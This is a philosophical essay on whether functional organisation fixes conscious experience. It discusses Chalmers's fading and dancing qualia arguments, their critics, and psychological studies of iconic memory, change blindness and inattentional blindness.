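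Maudlin and Bishop discuss computation. Bartlett, in *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience*, argues more generally that an experience can continue without the dispositions that functionalists take to be necessary for it. He builds on a thought experiment that Michael Antony described in 1994. Sam's pain starts when one region of his brain becomes active and sends a signal to another region that plans actions. Before the signal arrives, a device disables the planning region. The pain region is still active, but it can no longer lead Sam to plan how to find aspirin.

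If the ability to cause such plans is part of what makes a state pain, damage to a region that hasn't yet done anything should end Sam's pain at once. Functionalists who think losing one ability isn't enough to end the pain can imagine that the device disables more regions.

Bartlett thinks that a bare appeal to intuition will not persuade a functionalist here. Sydney Shoemaker distinguished the core realiser of a mental state, here the activity in the pain region, from its total realiser. The total realiser also includes whatever gives the core its usual causal relations, such as a working planning region. On this view, the planning region is part of what realises the pain even while it is idle, so damage to it can end the pain. Bartlett therefore adds that Sam is attending to his pain and grimacing, and that the planning region plays no part in producing the grimace. He then argues:

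1. Disabling the planning region can't immediately stop the grimace.
2. Ending the pain very probably would stop it immediately.
3. So disabling the planning region doesn't end the pain.

The second premise rests on the principle that when an experience a person is attending to changes, her dispositions to think, feel or act immediately change too. A functionalist could reply that some other state, which isn't painful, takes over as the cause of the grimace. Bartlett answers that the functionalist would have to predict the same result in hundreds of patients, and for every kind of experience, without explaining why the patients' responses never change.

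His own comparison with a car suggests an explanation. Pressing the brake pedal turns on the tail-lights and also pushes the pads that slow the wheels. If someone takes off the wheels, the pedal still turns on the lights, but the car can no longer brake. Similarly, the activity in Sam's pain region could still cause a grimace after it had stopped counting as pain. But the activity would then cause the grimace whether or not it was painful, which makes it hard to say that Sam grimaces because he is in pain. This is a serious problem for a functionalist, who defines pain by its causes and effects.

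Even if Bartlett is right, the claim that F fixes M could still be true, because it allows Sam's pain to stay the same while his functional organisation changes. Bartlett's argument challenges the stronger view that being in pain consists in having a certain functional role.

### Requiring the states to cause one another

Eric Barnes replied to Maudlin in 1991 that a computation needs the right causal history, and that Olympia's activity doesn't have it. In the lamp example, A stays on at the second step of the original loop because B is on, whereas with the drum it stays on because of a pin. With the backup connected, A would have gone off if B had been off, but B still has no effect on A in the actual run. If running a program requires its states to cause one another, Olympia isn't running the program, even when every spare copy works.

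Barnes's condition is reasonable, and a computational functionalist can adopt it without mentioning what a machine is made of. Maudlin ends up with a similar requirement, but he treats it as an addition to computational structure, while Barnes treats it as part of computation, so their disagreement is partly about what to call it. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, likewise objects that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. A computationalist might use this distinction to say that the unused branches belong to the algorithm, and that experience depends on the computations that occur.

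Barnes's condition doesn't settle whether Bishop's stripped robot still runs its program, because the robot's states have the right causes but its other branches are gone. Colin Klein's 2008 account of implementation allows that it does. Klein holds that computational activity depends on the dispositions of the material that is actually changing, so a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on others. The red square could be an input on which the robot still runs its program. If so, the robot never needed the unused branches, and computational functionalism can accept that experience depends on activity.

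Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* (2018), points out that Maudlin's argument about Olympia targets the narrower claim that some Turing machine can be conscious, and doesn't assume that rocks compute everything. In 2015 Klein had argued that a machine which merely reproduces a preset series of changes has a different architecture from a Turing machine, even if it would have behaved like one on other inputs. He classed it with Turing's O-machines, which get some of their steps from a source outside the ordinary computation. So Olympia may compute something, but its lack of a toothache would not show that a Turing machine running the same program lacks one.

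Klein's proposal still requires us to say which parts are active. Unit A in the lamp is active at every step, so its disposition to respond differently to other inputs belongs to an active part. But if A consists of several transistors, its response to other inputs may depend on some that stay off throughout a particular run. Whether the disposition belongs entirely to active parts then depends on the level of description. A functionalist has to choose a level here too, although the metal between Klara's gears is idle at any level.

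The emulation meets Barnes's condition if a neuron's record affects later records through the program that reads it. Even a silent neuron's record can do this, because the program has to read that the neuron is silent to calculate what its neighbours do next. Campero and colleagues similarly note that a value of 0 in an artificial network carries information. A playback of the emulation doesn't meet the condition, and connecting a million spare emulations to it would not change that.

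### Silent neurons

Some philosophers would say that idle parts belong to a system's causal structure and so help determine what it experiences now. Integrated information theory, for example, counts a silent neuron that could have fired as part of that structure. Another argument is that saying one event caused another implies, at least in ordinary cases, that the second would not have happened without the first. If so, any causal description of the brain already includes what would have happened under other conditions.

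A neuron's silence can make a difference, for example by letting another neuron fire that it would otherwise have inhibited. But this doesn't show that every idle part matters. A neuron that had been dead for a minute would also be silent, and its neighbours would fire in the same way for the next second, so the neuron's ability to fire doesn't affect what happens in that time. Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman have pointed out that someone who thinks this unused ability affects the experience needs a further theory of how it does so.

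Campero and colleagues also report Klein's point that anaesthetics presumably remove consciousness by preventing activity that would otherwise have occurred, rather than by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This fits the view that experience depends on activity, but it isn't a clean test, because an anaesthetic can reach both kinds of neuron.

A cleaner test would disable only the neurons that were going to stay silent while the person looked at the apple. If it worked, all her other neurons would fire exactly as they would have without the drug. She would say the apple looked red, and after the drug wore off she would remember it looking red, so we couldn't learn from her reports whether the idle neurons had mattered. But anyone who thinks disabling them could remove the experience has to accept that she might lose it halfway through a sentence and go on describing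 the apple without a pause.

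## Replacing the parts while keeping the description

Replacing a silent neuron with a chip that does the same job changes only the material, unlike disabling it, which changes what the brain would have done. Philosophers have tried to work out how such replacement would affect experience by imagining neurons being replaced one at a time.

### Absent and inverted experience

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts. Block called his case of the billion people with radios the Absent Qualia Argument. If seeing red is a state in a machine table, the nation of China would see red whenever its satellites displayed the right card. It is doubtful that the nation would see red, so it is also doubtful that seeing red is a machine-table state.

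For the crowd to match a brain part by part, each citizen would have to stand in for a neuron rather than a square of the table, receiving radio signals from some people and sending them to others. That would require 86 billion people, about ten times as many as are alive.

Block asks what he would say if X-rays showed thousands of trained fleas in his own head, each carrying out one square of a machine table. He can't decide whether he would still know that he had experiences. If he would, then at least one head full of fleas has experiences, but he replies that this assumes what he doubts. His case depends on there being no independent reason to think that such systems have experiences, and an argument from replacing neurons would provide one if it works.

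The inverted spectrum is the possibility that two people sort, match and name colours in the same way, although red things look to one as blue things look to the other. If two systems with the same functional organization could differ like this, that organization might guarantee that a system has some experience without determining which experience it has.

Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1975 that inverted qualia are possible but absent qualia are not. One effect of pain is the belief that one is in pain. If a state with no feel could do everything that pain does, including causing this belief, then the feel would make no difference to what anyone believes, and people couldn't know by introspection that they feel anything. Block answered that the feel might cause the belief in people even if something else causes it in another system. Similarly, the fluid in a hydraulic brake stops the car, even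 though an electric brake can do the same without fluid. Shoemaker defended his argument in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, but Block's answer seems right as far as it goes.

Zuboff, in *What Is a Mind?*, objects that Shoemaker compared a partial absence of qualia with a total inversion. If only some of a person's qualia were missing or inverted, they would clash with the rest, and it would be absurd for her not to respond. If they were all missing or all inverted, there would be nothing to clash with. So absence and inversion should either both be possible or both be impossible.

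Zuboff also doubts that a total inversion of colours would leave everything else the same. Blue and yellow blend into green. If green things looked to someone the way red things look to others, he thinks the blend would look wrong to her, even if she had seen it that way from birth. He suggests that each colour has its own relations to all the others, so no swap of colours could preserve those relations. That may be true of colours, but every other kind of experience would need a separate argument.

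### The principle of organizational invariance

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, denies that qualia can be absent or inverted in a functional isomorph. His principle of organizational invariance holds that if a system has conscious experiences, all its functional isomorphs, at a fine enough grain, have qualitatively identical ones. With F for a system's functional organization, including the state it is in, and Q for its experience, this means that for any conscious system x and any system y:

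F(x) = F(y) → Q(x) = Q(y)

Chalmers claims only that functional organization fixes experience under the laws of our world, which is the weak sense of "fix". He grants that a functional isomorph without experience is intelligible, but this is not evidence against his claim, just as the intelligibility of a world without relativity is not evidence against Einstein's theory.

### Fading qualia

Zenon Pylyshyn and others had imagined replacing neurons with chips since 1980. Chalmers turned the idea into the following argument:

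1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon isomorph of a conscious person, has no experience.
2. A series of systems leads from the person to Robot. Each differs from the one before by a single neuron, and all of them are functional isomorphs.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience either disappears at a single step or fades over many.
4. It does not disappear at a single step.
5. If it fades, some system in the series is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything it feels.
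6. No conscious and rational system is that wrong.
7. So Robot has experience after all.

The first chip needs tiny devices that convert incoming electrical signals and chemicals into digital form, and others that convert the chip's results back. Once the surgeons have replaced two neighbouring neurons, they can connect the chips directly. As the silicon region grows, the biochemistry remains only at its edges and finally disappears. If other brain cells, such as glia, affect the processing, the surgeons replace those too.

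Chalmers rejects the idea that experience would disappear suddenly, because replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, would then eliminate a whole field of experience. In all known fundamental laws, one quantity depends on another without such jumps. He adds that surgeons could switch experience on and off by swapping one neuron and its replacement chip back and forth. Such switching is less strange than it sounds, because experience may normally consist of separate frames with gaps between them, and a person could not notice a gap while having no experience.

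If experience fades instead, it is partly faded in a system partway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe. The original person is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, among bright uniforms and a shouting crowd. Joe sees pale pink where she sees bright red, and some shades that look different to her look the same to him. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as the mildest twinge. But because he is her functional isomorph, he still praises the vivid colours and complains about the noise and his headache.

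Chalmers thinks such a being is logically possible but not possible in fact. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their functioning changes too, and they don't insist that they are wide awake. In every familiar case, a conscious being that is rational and attentive can form roughly accurate judgements about its experience. Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved the principle. He compares Joe to Schrödinger's cat, which every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to deal with, though it doesn't settle which interpretation is right.

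### What Joe believes

John Searle described a subject who correctly realises, as silicon replaces more of her brain, that she is going blind. She wants to cry out, but hears her own voice say that she sees a red object.

Chalmers replies that the system has no room for her new beliefs. The remaining neurons are doing what they did before, when they supported thoughts about the game, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons did. Nothing in this activity corresponds to her horror. Searle might deny that functional organization fixes belief, just as he denies that it fixes experience, but he would still have to explain where her new belief came from. A loss of neurons could perhaps explain why someone has fewer beliefs, but it doesn't explain why she would gain an accurate new one about her sight.

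That suggests a better reply for Searle. If silicon can't support belief either, Joe's beliefs may fade along with his experiences. He would still say false things, but he might not believe them, so he might not be wrong about his experience. Chalmers's argument depends on Joe making real judgements, and someone who rejects a functional account of judgement can question whether he does.

Some real people are badly mistaken about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, or blindness denial, can't see but insist that they can. Chalmers answers that these patients' ability to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe reasons as well as the original person. In a 2023 book, Block objected that this answer begs the question. Joe's introspection fails completely, which would normally count as a malfunction. Chalmers can deny that it is one only by assuming that malfunction depends on a system's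 functional organization and not on what it is made of.

Block's objection is fair. It leaves Chalmers appealing to what we know of ordinary people, and we have no experience of brains that are half silicon. But Joe would still be a very strange case, because no test of his reasoning, memory or eyesight would reveal anything wrong.

### Vague boundaries

Taking one grain from a heap of sand still leaves a heap, but repeating the step eventually leaves a single grain. This is the sorites paradox, and some critics say the argument from replacing neurons one by one relies on the same faulty reasoning. Chalmers answers that he never assumes each replacement preserves experience. He allows for a continuum of cases and argues on other grounds that the middle cases are impossible.

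In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) grants that the argument isn't a simple sorites but thinks vagueness can still defeat it. Suppose an experience is a certain pattern of brain activity, just as water is liquid H₂O rather than any liquid that behaves like water. Mogensen compares replacing neurons to replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze statue, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else.

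The pattern of activity likewise stays the same from the person to Robot, but it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is brain activity.

| Stage | Does the system have the original vivid experience? | Does it have a fainter one? |
|---|---|---|
| Few neurons replaced | Yes | No |
| About half replaced | Indeterminate | No |
| Nearly all replaced | No | No |

Nobody in this series sees pale pink, and no single replacement definitely ends the experience. It is indeterminate whether Joe has any experience, so he is not a conscious being who is wrong about what he feels. He says he is conscious when this isn't definitely true, but anyone who thinks Robot has no experience already accepts that Robot does the same.

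Mogensen's reply works only if experience can have borderline cases. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it intuitive that it can't. But people evolved from single cells through small changes, and it is hard to believe that experience began abruptly with one of those changes.

It also requires a kind of holism. Suppose that the surgeons start with all the neurons that carry visual information. We might expect Joe to lose his sight and keep his hearing, in which case he would be blind without knowing it. Mogensen avoids this by holding that the rest of the activity can't produce experience by itself. The neurons that carry sound produce an experience only as part of a brain-wide pattern, and that whole pattern either counts as brain activity or doesn't. (Someone who is blind because of damage to the visual cortex can still hear, because her brain has a complete pattern that contains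 no visual information. In Joe, the visual information is still there, in the chips.)

This assumption is disputable, but Chalmers himself has accepted a version of holism about experience. Those who reject it often do so because they think that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for a visual experience, even if the subject can't report it. If they are right, people's judgements can fail to match their experience even when their brains are healthy, and Chalmers loses his reason for ruling Joe out. Mogensen's defence shows that someone who already thinks experience has to be brain activity can accept that people are good judges of their own experience and still deny that Robot has any. It doesn't show that this view of experience is correct.

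Mogensen also offers a reply for philosophers who think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On their view, replacing one particular neuron does end the experience. Mogensen imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks repeatedly, pressing more lightly on the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay equally bright until there is no sentence left. An experience might likewise represent bright colours until it stops. The analogy works better for colours than for headaches, because it is harder to separate the intensity of a headache from the intensity of the experience.

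A different defence of sudden loss comes from Sebastián and Martínez (2024), who imagine that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to this equation:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

L stands for the number of active neurons, on a suitable scale. When L is 0, H can stay at 1. As L decreases to −0.25, this stable value falls to about 0.71. If L decreases any further, the only stable value is 0, so losing one more neuron makes experience collapse. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. The equation also doesn't avoid a case like Joe's, because H passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it falls.

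### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument works, Robot might see blue where the person sees red. The systems between them would then see intermediate colours, but they would not be systematically wrong, since they could still have intense experiences and see all the distinctions they report. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument against inverted qualia:

1. Suppose that two functional isomorphs, a person and a silicon system, look at an apple, and that the person sees red and the system sees blue.
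2. Then two systems in the series between them differ in at most a tenth of their parts and have noticeably different experiences.
3. A switch can turn one of these systems into the other while it looks at the apple.
4. The switch doesn't change the system's functional organization, so the subject notices nothing.
5. But a rational subject who is paying attention can notice a large change in her experience.
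6. So the two isomorphs can't have different experiences.

To find the two neighbouring systems, take the cases where surgeons have replaced 0, 10, 20 per cent of the brain and so on up to 100. Let D be the difference between seeing red and seeing blue, and let d₁ to d₁₀ be the differences at the ten steps. Since small differences must add up to at least the large one:

D ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀, so at least one step is D/10 or more

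For example, if red and blue were 100 units apart and people could notice a difference of 5 units, ten unnoticeable steps would cover less than half the distance.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the noticeable step is the first one. The person sees red, and Bill, whose brain is the same except that silicon replaces one small part, sees blue. Surgeons now put a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in the person's head, with a switch that controls whether it or her own neural circuit affects the rest of her brain. Both circuits receive the same signals and stay in matching states. At first her neural circuit is active, and she sees red. Flipping the switch makes her just like Bill except for an idle neural circuit, so she sees blue. If someone keeps flipping it, her experience alternates between red and blue. Her functional organization is the same as it would have been without the switch, so she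 doesn't exclaim, hesitate or lose her train of thought.

Chalmers points out that if experiences could change unnoticed in this way, it might be happening to everyone all the time, since the molecules in a working brain change constantly while the neurons keep their roles. He also says that someone could perform the experiment in principle and that the subject would report a constant shade of red, which he thinks would be hard to dispute as evidence. But people who believe in dancing qualia predict the same report, so it could not favour either side. The premise that people can notice large changes in their experience needs support from ordinary cases.

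The argument doesn't exclude a very mild inversion, such as dark red for a slightly darker red, because ten unnoticeable steps could produce it. Chalmers answers that colour experience probably depends on a small part of the visual cortex, so a single switch could make the whole change. The part switched can't be too large, because switching half the brain might create a new person, who would have no change to notice. The argument also doesn't exclude inversions at the unattended edge of vision, or those that result from differences in speed or past history. Chalmers finds these exceptions possible but arbitrary.

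If Robot had no experience, dancing qualia would also occur, and the person's qualia would switch between vivid and faint. In 1995 Chalmers considered this a stronger argument against absent qualia than the fading argument, but by 2010 he preferred the fading argument.

### A change of experience or an experience of change

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) reply to the second argument in *Let's Dance!*. They call the man CarboBob when his own visual cortex is connected and SiliBob when a silicon one is. When the switch turns CarboBob into SiliBob, there is a change of experience, in the sense that one system saw red and the other sees blue. It doesn't follow that either has an experience of change. They think Chalmers confuses the two because he describes everything as happening to a single "I".

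They give three reasons to think that SiliBob would not experience a change:

- **Memory:** remembering how something looked probably uses some of the same mechanisms as seeing it. SiliBob would therefore remember the apple as blue.
- **Copying:** suppose that each flip destroys the whole brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. SiliBob's experience would be the same if CarboBob had never existed.
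- **Physical state:** if experiences depend on physical states, an experience of change needs a physical state too. SiliBob's state is the same as if his silicon cortex had been connected all along, and in that case he would experience no change.

These points explain why the subject wouldn't notice the change, but Chalmers already agrees that the subject wouldn't. He finds it implausible that someone could see red, then see blue a second later, and sincerely say that nothing had happened. A false memory explains how this could happen but doesn't make it less strange. The reply is stronger if CarboBob and SiliBob are two subjects, but van Heuveln and colleagues decline to say that they are. People survive the loss of small parts of their brains, so replacing a small part presumably doesn't create a new person.

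### Half a visual cortex

In Zuboff's version of the replacement argument, a surgeon secretly replaces the left half of a person's visual cortex, which handles the right side of what she sees, with a gadget that has the same inputs from the eyes and the same effects on the rest of the brain. If the material mattered, the left side of a page might then look normal to her while the right side looked strange or disappeared. Yet she would describe the two sides as alike, and couldn't honestly do otherwise. She would have both experiences at the same time, so she wouldn't need to compare one moment with the next, and the explanation from memory doesn't apply. The argument does assume that a local change of material could change one part of experience and leave the rest alone, which Mogensen's holism denies.

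Zuboff claims more for his argument than Chalmers claims for his. We can know from the gadget's description alone that the woman will talk, think and act as before. Zuboff says it would be absurd to be certain of this if her experience might have changed. He concludes that we know a priori that whatever preserves the mind's functions preserves its experience, as a matter of logic and not only of natural law.

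This argument is incomplete. We can tell that her speech will be the same without knowing anything about her experience, because the gadget sends her speech centre the same signals. Someone who thinks that experience has no effect on the brain can be just as certain of what she will say and still wonder what she sees. Zuboff needs the further claim that a person's functions can't go on as normal while the experience they respond to changes, and that claim is very close to the functionalism he wants to prove.

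Chalmers gives two reasons for his more modest conclusion. First, Joe and the dancing colours are intelligible, however unlikely. Second, even if they weren't, both arguments start from the fact that a person has certain experiences. We know this from experience, and it isn't obvious that logic alone could guarantee that a brain has any. He calls the resulting view nonreductive functionalism, which holds that functional organization is enough for experience by natural law, whether or not experience is something beyond that organization.

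Zuboff also differs from Chalmers on what the surgeon has to preserve. Zuboff imagines replacing a person's visual cortex with a shell that emits random impulses, which on one occasion happen to be the right ones. Since the person would say and do the same things, he thinks everything must look the same to her. But if the shell replaced her whole brain, and by luck her body still moved and spoke as usual, he thinks there would be no mind at all. Her words and movements would be the same in both cases, so they can't be what preserves experience. Zuboff relies instead on the mental functions in the rest of her brain, so he has to say which parts of the brain count as carrying out a mental function and which only supply it with signals.

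### From separate chips to one computer

Robot has a separate chip for every neuron, whereas the emulation's records all share one program. To get closer to the emulation, Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people. They gradually combine their jobs, keeping written notes of each part's state, until one person does all the work, which is nearly the Chinese room. He concludes that if the notes still affect one another as the neurons did, the whole system has the original experiences, though the person writing the notes does not. One could combine Robot's chips in the same way until a single processor did all their work.

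Under integrated information theory, this conclusion is false because the processor is shared. The theory could also allow experience to end abruptly, since a small change can affect which set of units has the highest φₛ. Chalmers argues that any point at which experience suddenly vanished would be arbitrary. Here the theory's rule would determine the point, although he could still object to the suddenness itself.

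All these arguments assume that something other than a neuron can do a neuron's job. Chalmers isn't worried by practical obstacles, such as a lack of room in the skull for the chips. He says that even if no chip could possibly do the job, his principle would be unaffected, because there would be no silicon system for it to apply to. But then, as with Cao's claim about living matter, the principle would give us no reason to think that the emulation sees red.

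## Whether experience can change without the subject noticing

In Chalmers's thought experiment, surgeons flip a switch that supposedly changes a person's experience of an apple from red to blue, yet she goes on talking as before. Chalmers rejects this possibility because he thinks an attentive, rational person can notice a large change in her experience. People often miss changes, but whether this counts against him depends on why they miss them.

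| Why the person misses the change | Example | What would let her notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The change is too small | The apple turns very slightly darker | Comparing both shades with a third |
| Her attention or memory fails | A chair vanishes from a photograph while she is looking at the people in it | Looking at the chair |
| Nothing in her can register the change | The surgeons' switch | Nothing, because her brain responds to everything as it would have without the flip |

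### A chain of shades

Suppose again that red and blue are 100 units apart and that a person can't notice a difference of less than 5 units. We line up 26 patches, each 4 units further from red than the one before. The first is red and the last is blue, but she can't tell any patch from its neighbour. Let Q(n) be the experience that patch n gives her. If patches that she can't tell apart always gave her the same experience, then:

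Q(1) = Q(2) = … = Q(26)

Suppose a subject sees a row of coloured patches and can't tell any patch from its neighbours, but the first looks red to her and the last looks blue. At least one pair of neighbours must then give her different experiences, although she can't tell them apart. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by denying that each patch has one fixed look, since a colour can look slightly different beside different neighbours. Colours do shift in this way, but to avoid the conclusion, the shifts would have to occur at the right places in every such row.

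Her brain still responds to the difference between patches 1 and 2. She can distinguish patch 1 from patch 3 because they are 8 units apart, but patches 2 and 3 look the same to her. By comparing patches 1 and 2 with patch 3, she can work out that patches 1 and 2 differ. After the surgeons flip the switch, no third patch would help her, because she would make every comparison as before.

Daniel Simons and colleagues also found in 2000 that people often miss a change in an object's colour if it happens slowly enough. Chalmers's premise is therefore more plausible for sudden changes, such as the one the switch produces.

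In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson used another chain of small changes to argue that people are not always in a position to know what state they are in. In his example, a woman feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she thinks carefully about whether she feels cold.

1. Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
2. Divide the morning into moments a thousandth of a second apart. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she also feels cold at the next.
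3. So if she feels cold at one moment, she feels cold at the next.
4. She feels cold at dawn, so she feels cold at noon.
5. But she doesn't feel cold at noon. So at some moment she feels cold without knowing it.

The second step depends on what knowledge requires. Her confidence that she feels cold, and her grounds for it, hardly change in a thousandth of a second. If she no longer felt cold at the next moment, she would be almost as confident of something false, and her true belief a moment earlier would have been too lucky to count as knowledge. The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, but Williamson holds that it would work even if "feels cold" had an exact boundary.

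Critics have replied that Williamson treats the feeling and the judgement as separate things, like the temperature of a room and the reading on a thermometer. If feeling cold partly consists in being disposed to judge that one feels cold, the feeling can't so easily occur without the judgement, or the judgement without the feeling. A functionalist could well say this. Even if Williamson is right, the woman fails to know whether she feels cold only near the boundary between feeling cold and not feeling cold. His argument gives no reason to think she could go from freezing to hot in an instant without noticing.

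### Sperling's letters

People who see a card of letters for a split second often insist that they saw more than they can report. To test this, Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, flashed cards for 50 milliseconds to five people. When a card had three rows of four letters and digits, they could write down only 4.3 of the 12 symbols on average. A separate test with fewer letters found no consistent difference between flashes of 15 and 500 milliseconds, so the short exposure did not cause this limit.

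Sperling then asked for only one row. A high, middle or low tone told people which row to report, but it usually sounded only after the card had gone. Since nobody could predict the row, their answers were a sample of what they had available from the whole card, just as exam questions sample what a student knows:

symbols available = 3 × average number correct in the chosen row

| When the tone sounded | Symbols available, out of 12 |
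|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds before the card appeared | 9.8 |
| As the card disappeared | 9.1 |
| 1 second after the card disappeared | About 4.6 |
| No tone; report the whole card | 4.3 |

For a fraction of a second, then, people had about twice as many symbols available as they could report. Psychologists call this brief store iconic memory. In 2003 Rogier Landman, Henk Spekreijse and Victor Lamme reported a version of the experiment with eight rectangles, some upright and some lying flat. The rectangles disappeared and came back after a gap, sometimes with one turned. People could keep track of about four, but if a cue pointed to the relevant rectangle during the gap, they did well on nearly all eight, even when the cue came more than a second after the rectangles had disappeared.

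### Whether experience outruns access

In *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, Block (2001) argues from results like Sperling's that people experience more than they can access, that is, use in thought, report and the control of action. Philosophers call this overflow. In Block's view, Sperling's subjects experienced the shapes of all or nearly all the letters but lacked the attention to identify more than a few. Block has been a subject in the experiment and says this is what it is like.

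Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache hold that information becomes conscious only when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. On this account, the unreported letters could have become available in this way but had not. The subjects could have seen any letter by attending to it, and they mistook this ability for seeing all the letters. Block compares the supposed mistake to thinking that a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever one looks.

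He replies with a 1968 experiment by Liss, who compared letters shown for 9 milliseconds without a mask with letters shown for 40 milliseconds and followed by a mask, a second image that interrupts the processing of the first. People judged the masked letters brighter and sharper but could report only one in four of them, compared with three in four of the unmasked letters. There is no evidence that they could have reported any masked letter they chose, so the comparison with a refrigerator light doesn't explain why they thought they had seen all four.

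A simpler reply is that people in Sperling's and Landman's experiments had only a sparse or generic impression. On this view, they saw several sharp, letter-like shapes, but not exactly which shape each one was. Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, cite a study that let people in these tasks say that their experience was partial, and they reported partial and generic experiences. Block had objected that the generic account doesn't fit what the experience is like. But someone who says she saw all the letters may not mean that she saw the exact shape of each, and the study, which asked more careful questions, suggests that people often don't mean that.

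*Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes overflow as the claim that people can have experiences they are not aware of having. If they can, Chalmers's premise is less secure than it seems. But in Sperling's experiment, the person would have reported a different row if she had heard a different tone, so her brain had registered the letters she left out. In Chalmers's case, the subject's brain would register nothing different after the surgeons flipped the switch.

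### How well people judge what they have seen

*Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* (Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld, 2025) tested whether people can tell how accurate their reports from iconic memory are. The researchers showed 101 people a ring of coloured letters for 250 milliseconds. Either 250 milliseconds or 8 seconds later, each person said where a particular letter had been and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers added a letter after each correct answer and removed one after each mistake, which kept accuracy near 50 per cent at both delays.

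People managed slightly larger rings at the short delay than after 8 seconds, as we would expect from Sperling's results. But at the short delay their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they had answered correctly, though still better than chance. Comay and colleagues measured this by, roughly, the chance that a correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. They take the result as evidence against the view that people consciously see everything in iconic memory in full detail.

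They also mention other explanations. The longer delay gave people more time to think about their answers, and a task that requires people to locate one letter may not detect an experience of letter-like shapes. Someone might also experience the letters in detail but be unable to use all of that experience to judge her own accuracy. Block could therefore accept the result and still believe in overflow.

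### Change blindness

In 1997 Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark showed people two versions of a photograph in alternation, with a blank screen for 80 milliseconds between pictures. The two versions differed in some way, such as an object's colour or position. People took about 11 seconds on average to find a change to a detail of little interest. Without the blanks, they found changes in about a second, because the sudden change drew their attention.

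Psychologists disagree about what happens before people find the change. Viewers may never have experienced the detail, may have experienced it but kept no memory of it, or may have remembered it without comparing it with the new picture. On the last two explanations, a person's experience changes without her noticing. But Chalmers's premise is about someone who is paying attention, and a viewer who is looking at the right detail usually sees it change at once.

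People can also fail to report something in plain view while they are concentrating on something else, which is called inattentional blindness. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) describes five experiments on it with more than 25,000 people. In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line also appeared to the left or right. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6 per cent said no. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had said no, 63.6 per cent chose the correct side, whereas guessing would give 50 per cent. This would be expected if about 27 per cent of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, or if many of them had a faint impression of the line.

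In a larger test, people who were very confident they had noticed nothing also did better than chance as a group. In another experiment, an extra shape moved across the screen for five seconds. Of the people shown the shape, 29 per cent said they hadn't noticed anything new, while only 7 per cent of those not shown it said they had. Nartker and colleagues conclude that people are biased towards saying no. Some participants may have been aware of more than they reported.

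Asking the person with the switch to guess would not help in the same way. If surgeons flipped the switch on a random half of the trials and asked her each time whether the apple had changed colour, she would guess no better than chance.

### Changes that nothing can register

Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia*, describe a case closer to the switch. An information-processing system may use some of its internal states to control rapid movements, then overwrite them before its self-monitoring processes can inspect them. The system can't detect changes in these states by introspection, but someone else could measure how the changes affect its movements. The switch doesn't have even these effects. Reflection can't reveal the change in slow switching either, but that change is in the content of a thought.

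Gilbert Harman argues that people are not aware of everything in their own experiences. When Eloise looks at a tree, she is aware of the tree and its colours, but not of the features of her experience that make it an experience of a tree, which Harman compares to the paint on a canvas. Someone who holds a substrate view could say that replacing her neurons with silicon changes this "mental paint", and that she doesn't notice because she is never aware of the paint. That would explain why she misses the change, but it would no longer be a change in how things look to her. On Harman's view, an apple would look blue to her only if her experience represented it as blue, and this would affect how she functions.

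### Two coffee tasters

In *Quining Qualia* (1988), Daniel Dennett imagines two coffee tasters at Maxwell House, Chase and Sanborn. Both liked the company's coffee when they started work there six years ago, and neither likes it now. Chase says that the coffee tastes the same to him as it always did, but that he has become harder to please. Sanborn says that his standards haven't changed, but that the coffee no longer tastes the same to him.

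Either Chase or Sanborn could be wrong. The taste may have slowly changed for Chase, along with his memory of the old taste. Sanborn's memory may be faulty, and the coffee may taste to him exactly as it did before. Neither can settle this by introspection, because each has to compare today's taste with a memory.

Tests might help somewhat. If Sanborn has become worse at telling coffees apart, for example, something has probably changed in the early processing of taste. But Dennett thinks no test could settle every question a believer in qualia might ask. Suppose a change in the brain could have altered either the taste itself or the taster's reaction to it, with the same effect on everything he says and does. Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which happened, because he thinks a difference must be detectable by someone, if only the taster, to be real.

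If Dennett is right, the switch can't turn red into blue without anyone being able to tell, and functionalists quickly win the argument. A realist about experience will answer that a thing can be real even if nobody can detect it. For example, nobody can now find out whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, but he had either an even number or an odd one. Dennett could reply that someone could have counted the hairs at the time, whereas nobody could ever have detected the change from red to blue. He could add that experience is supposed to be how things are for the subject, so it can hardly change if nothing changes for the subject.

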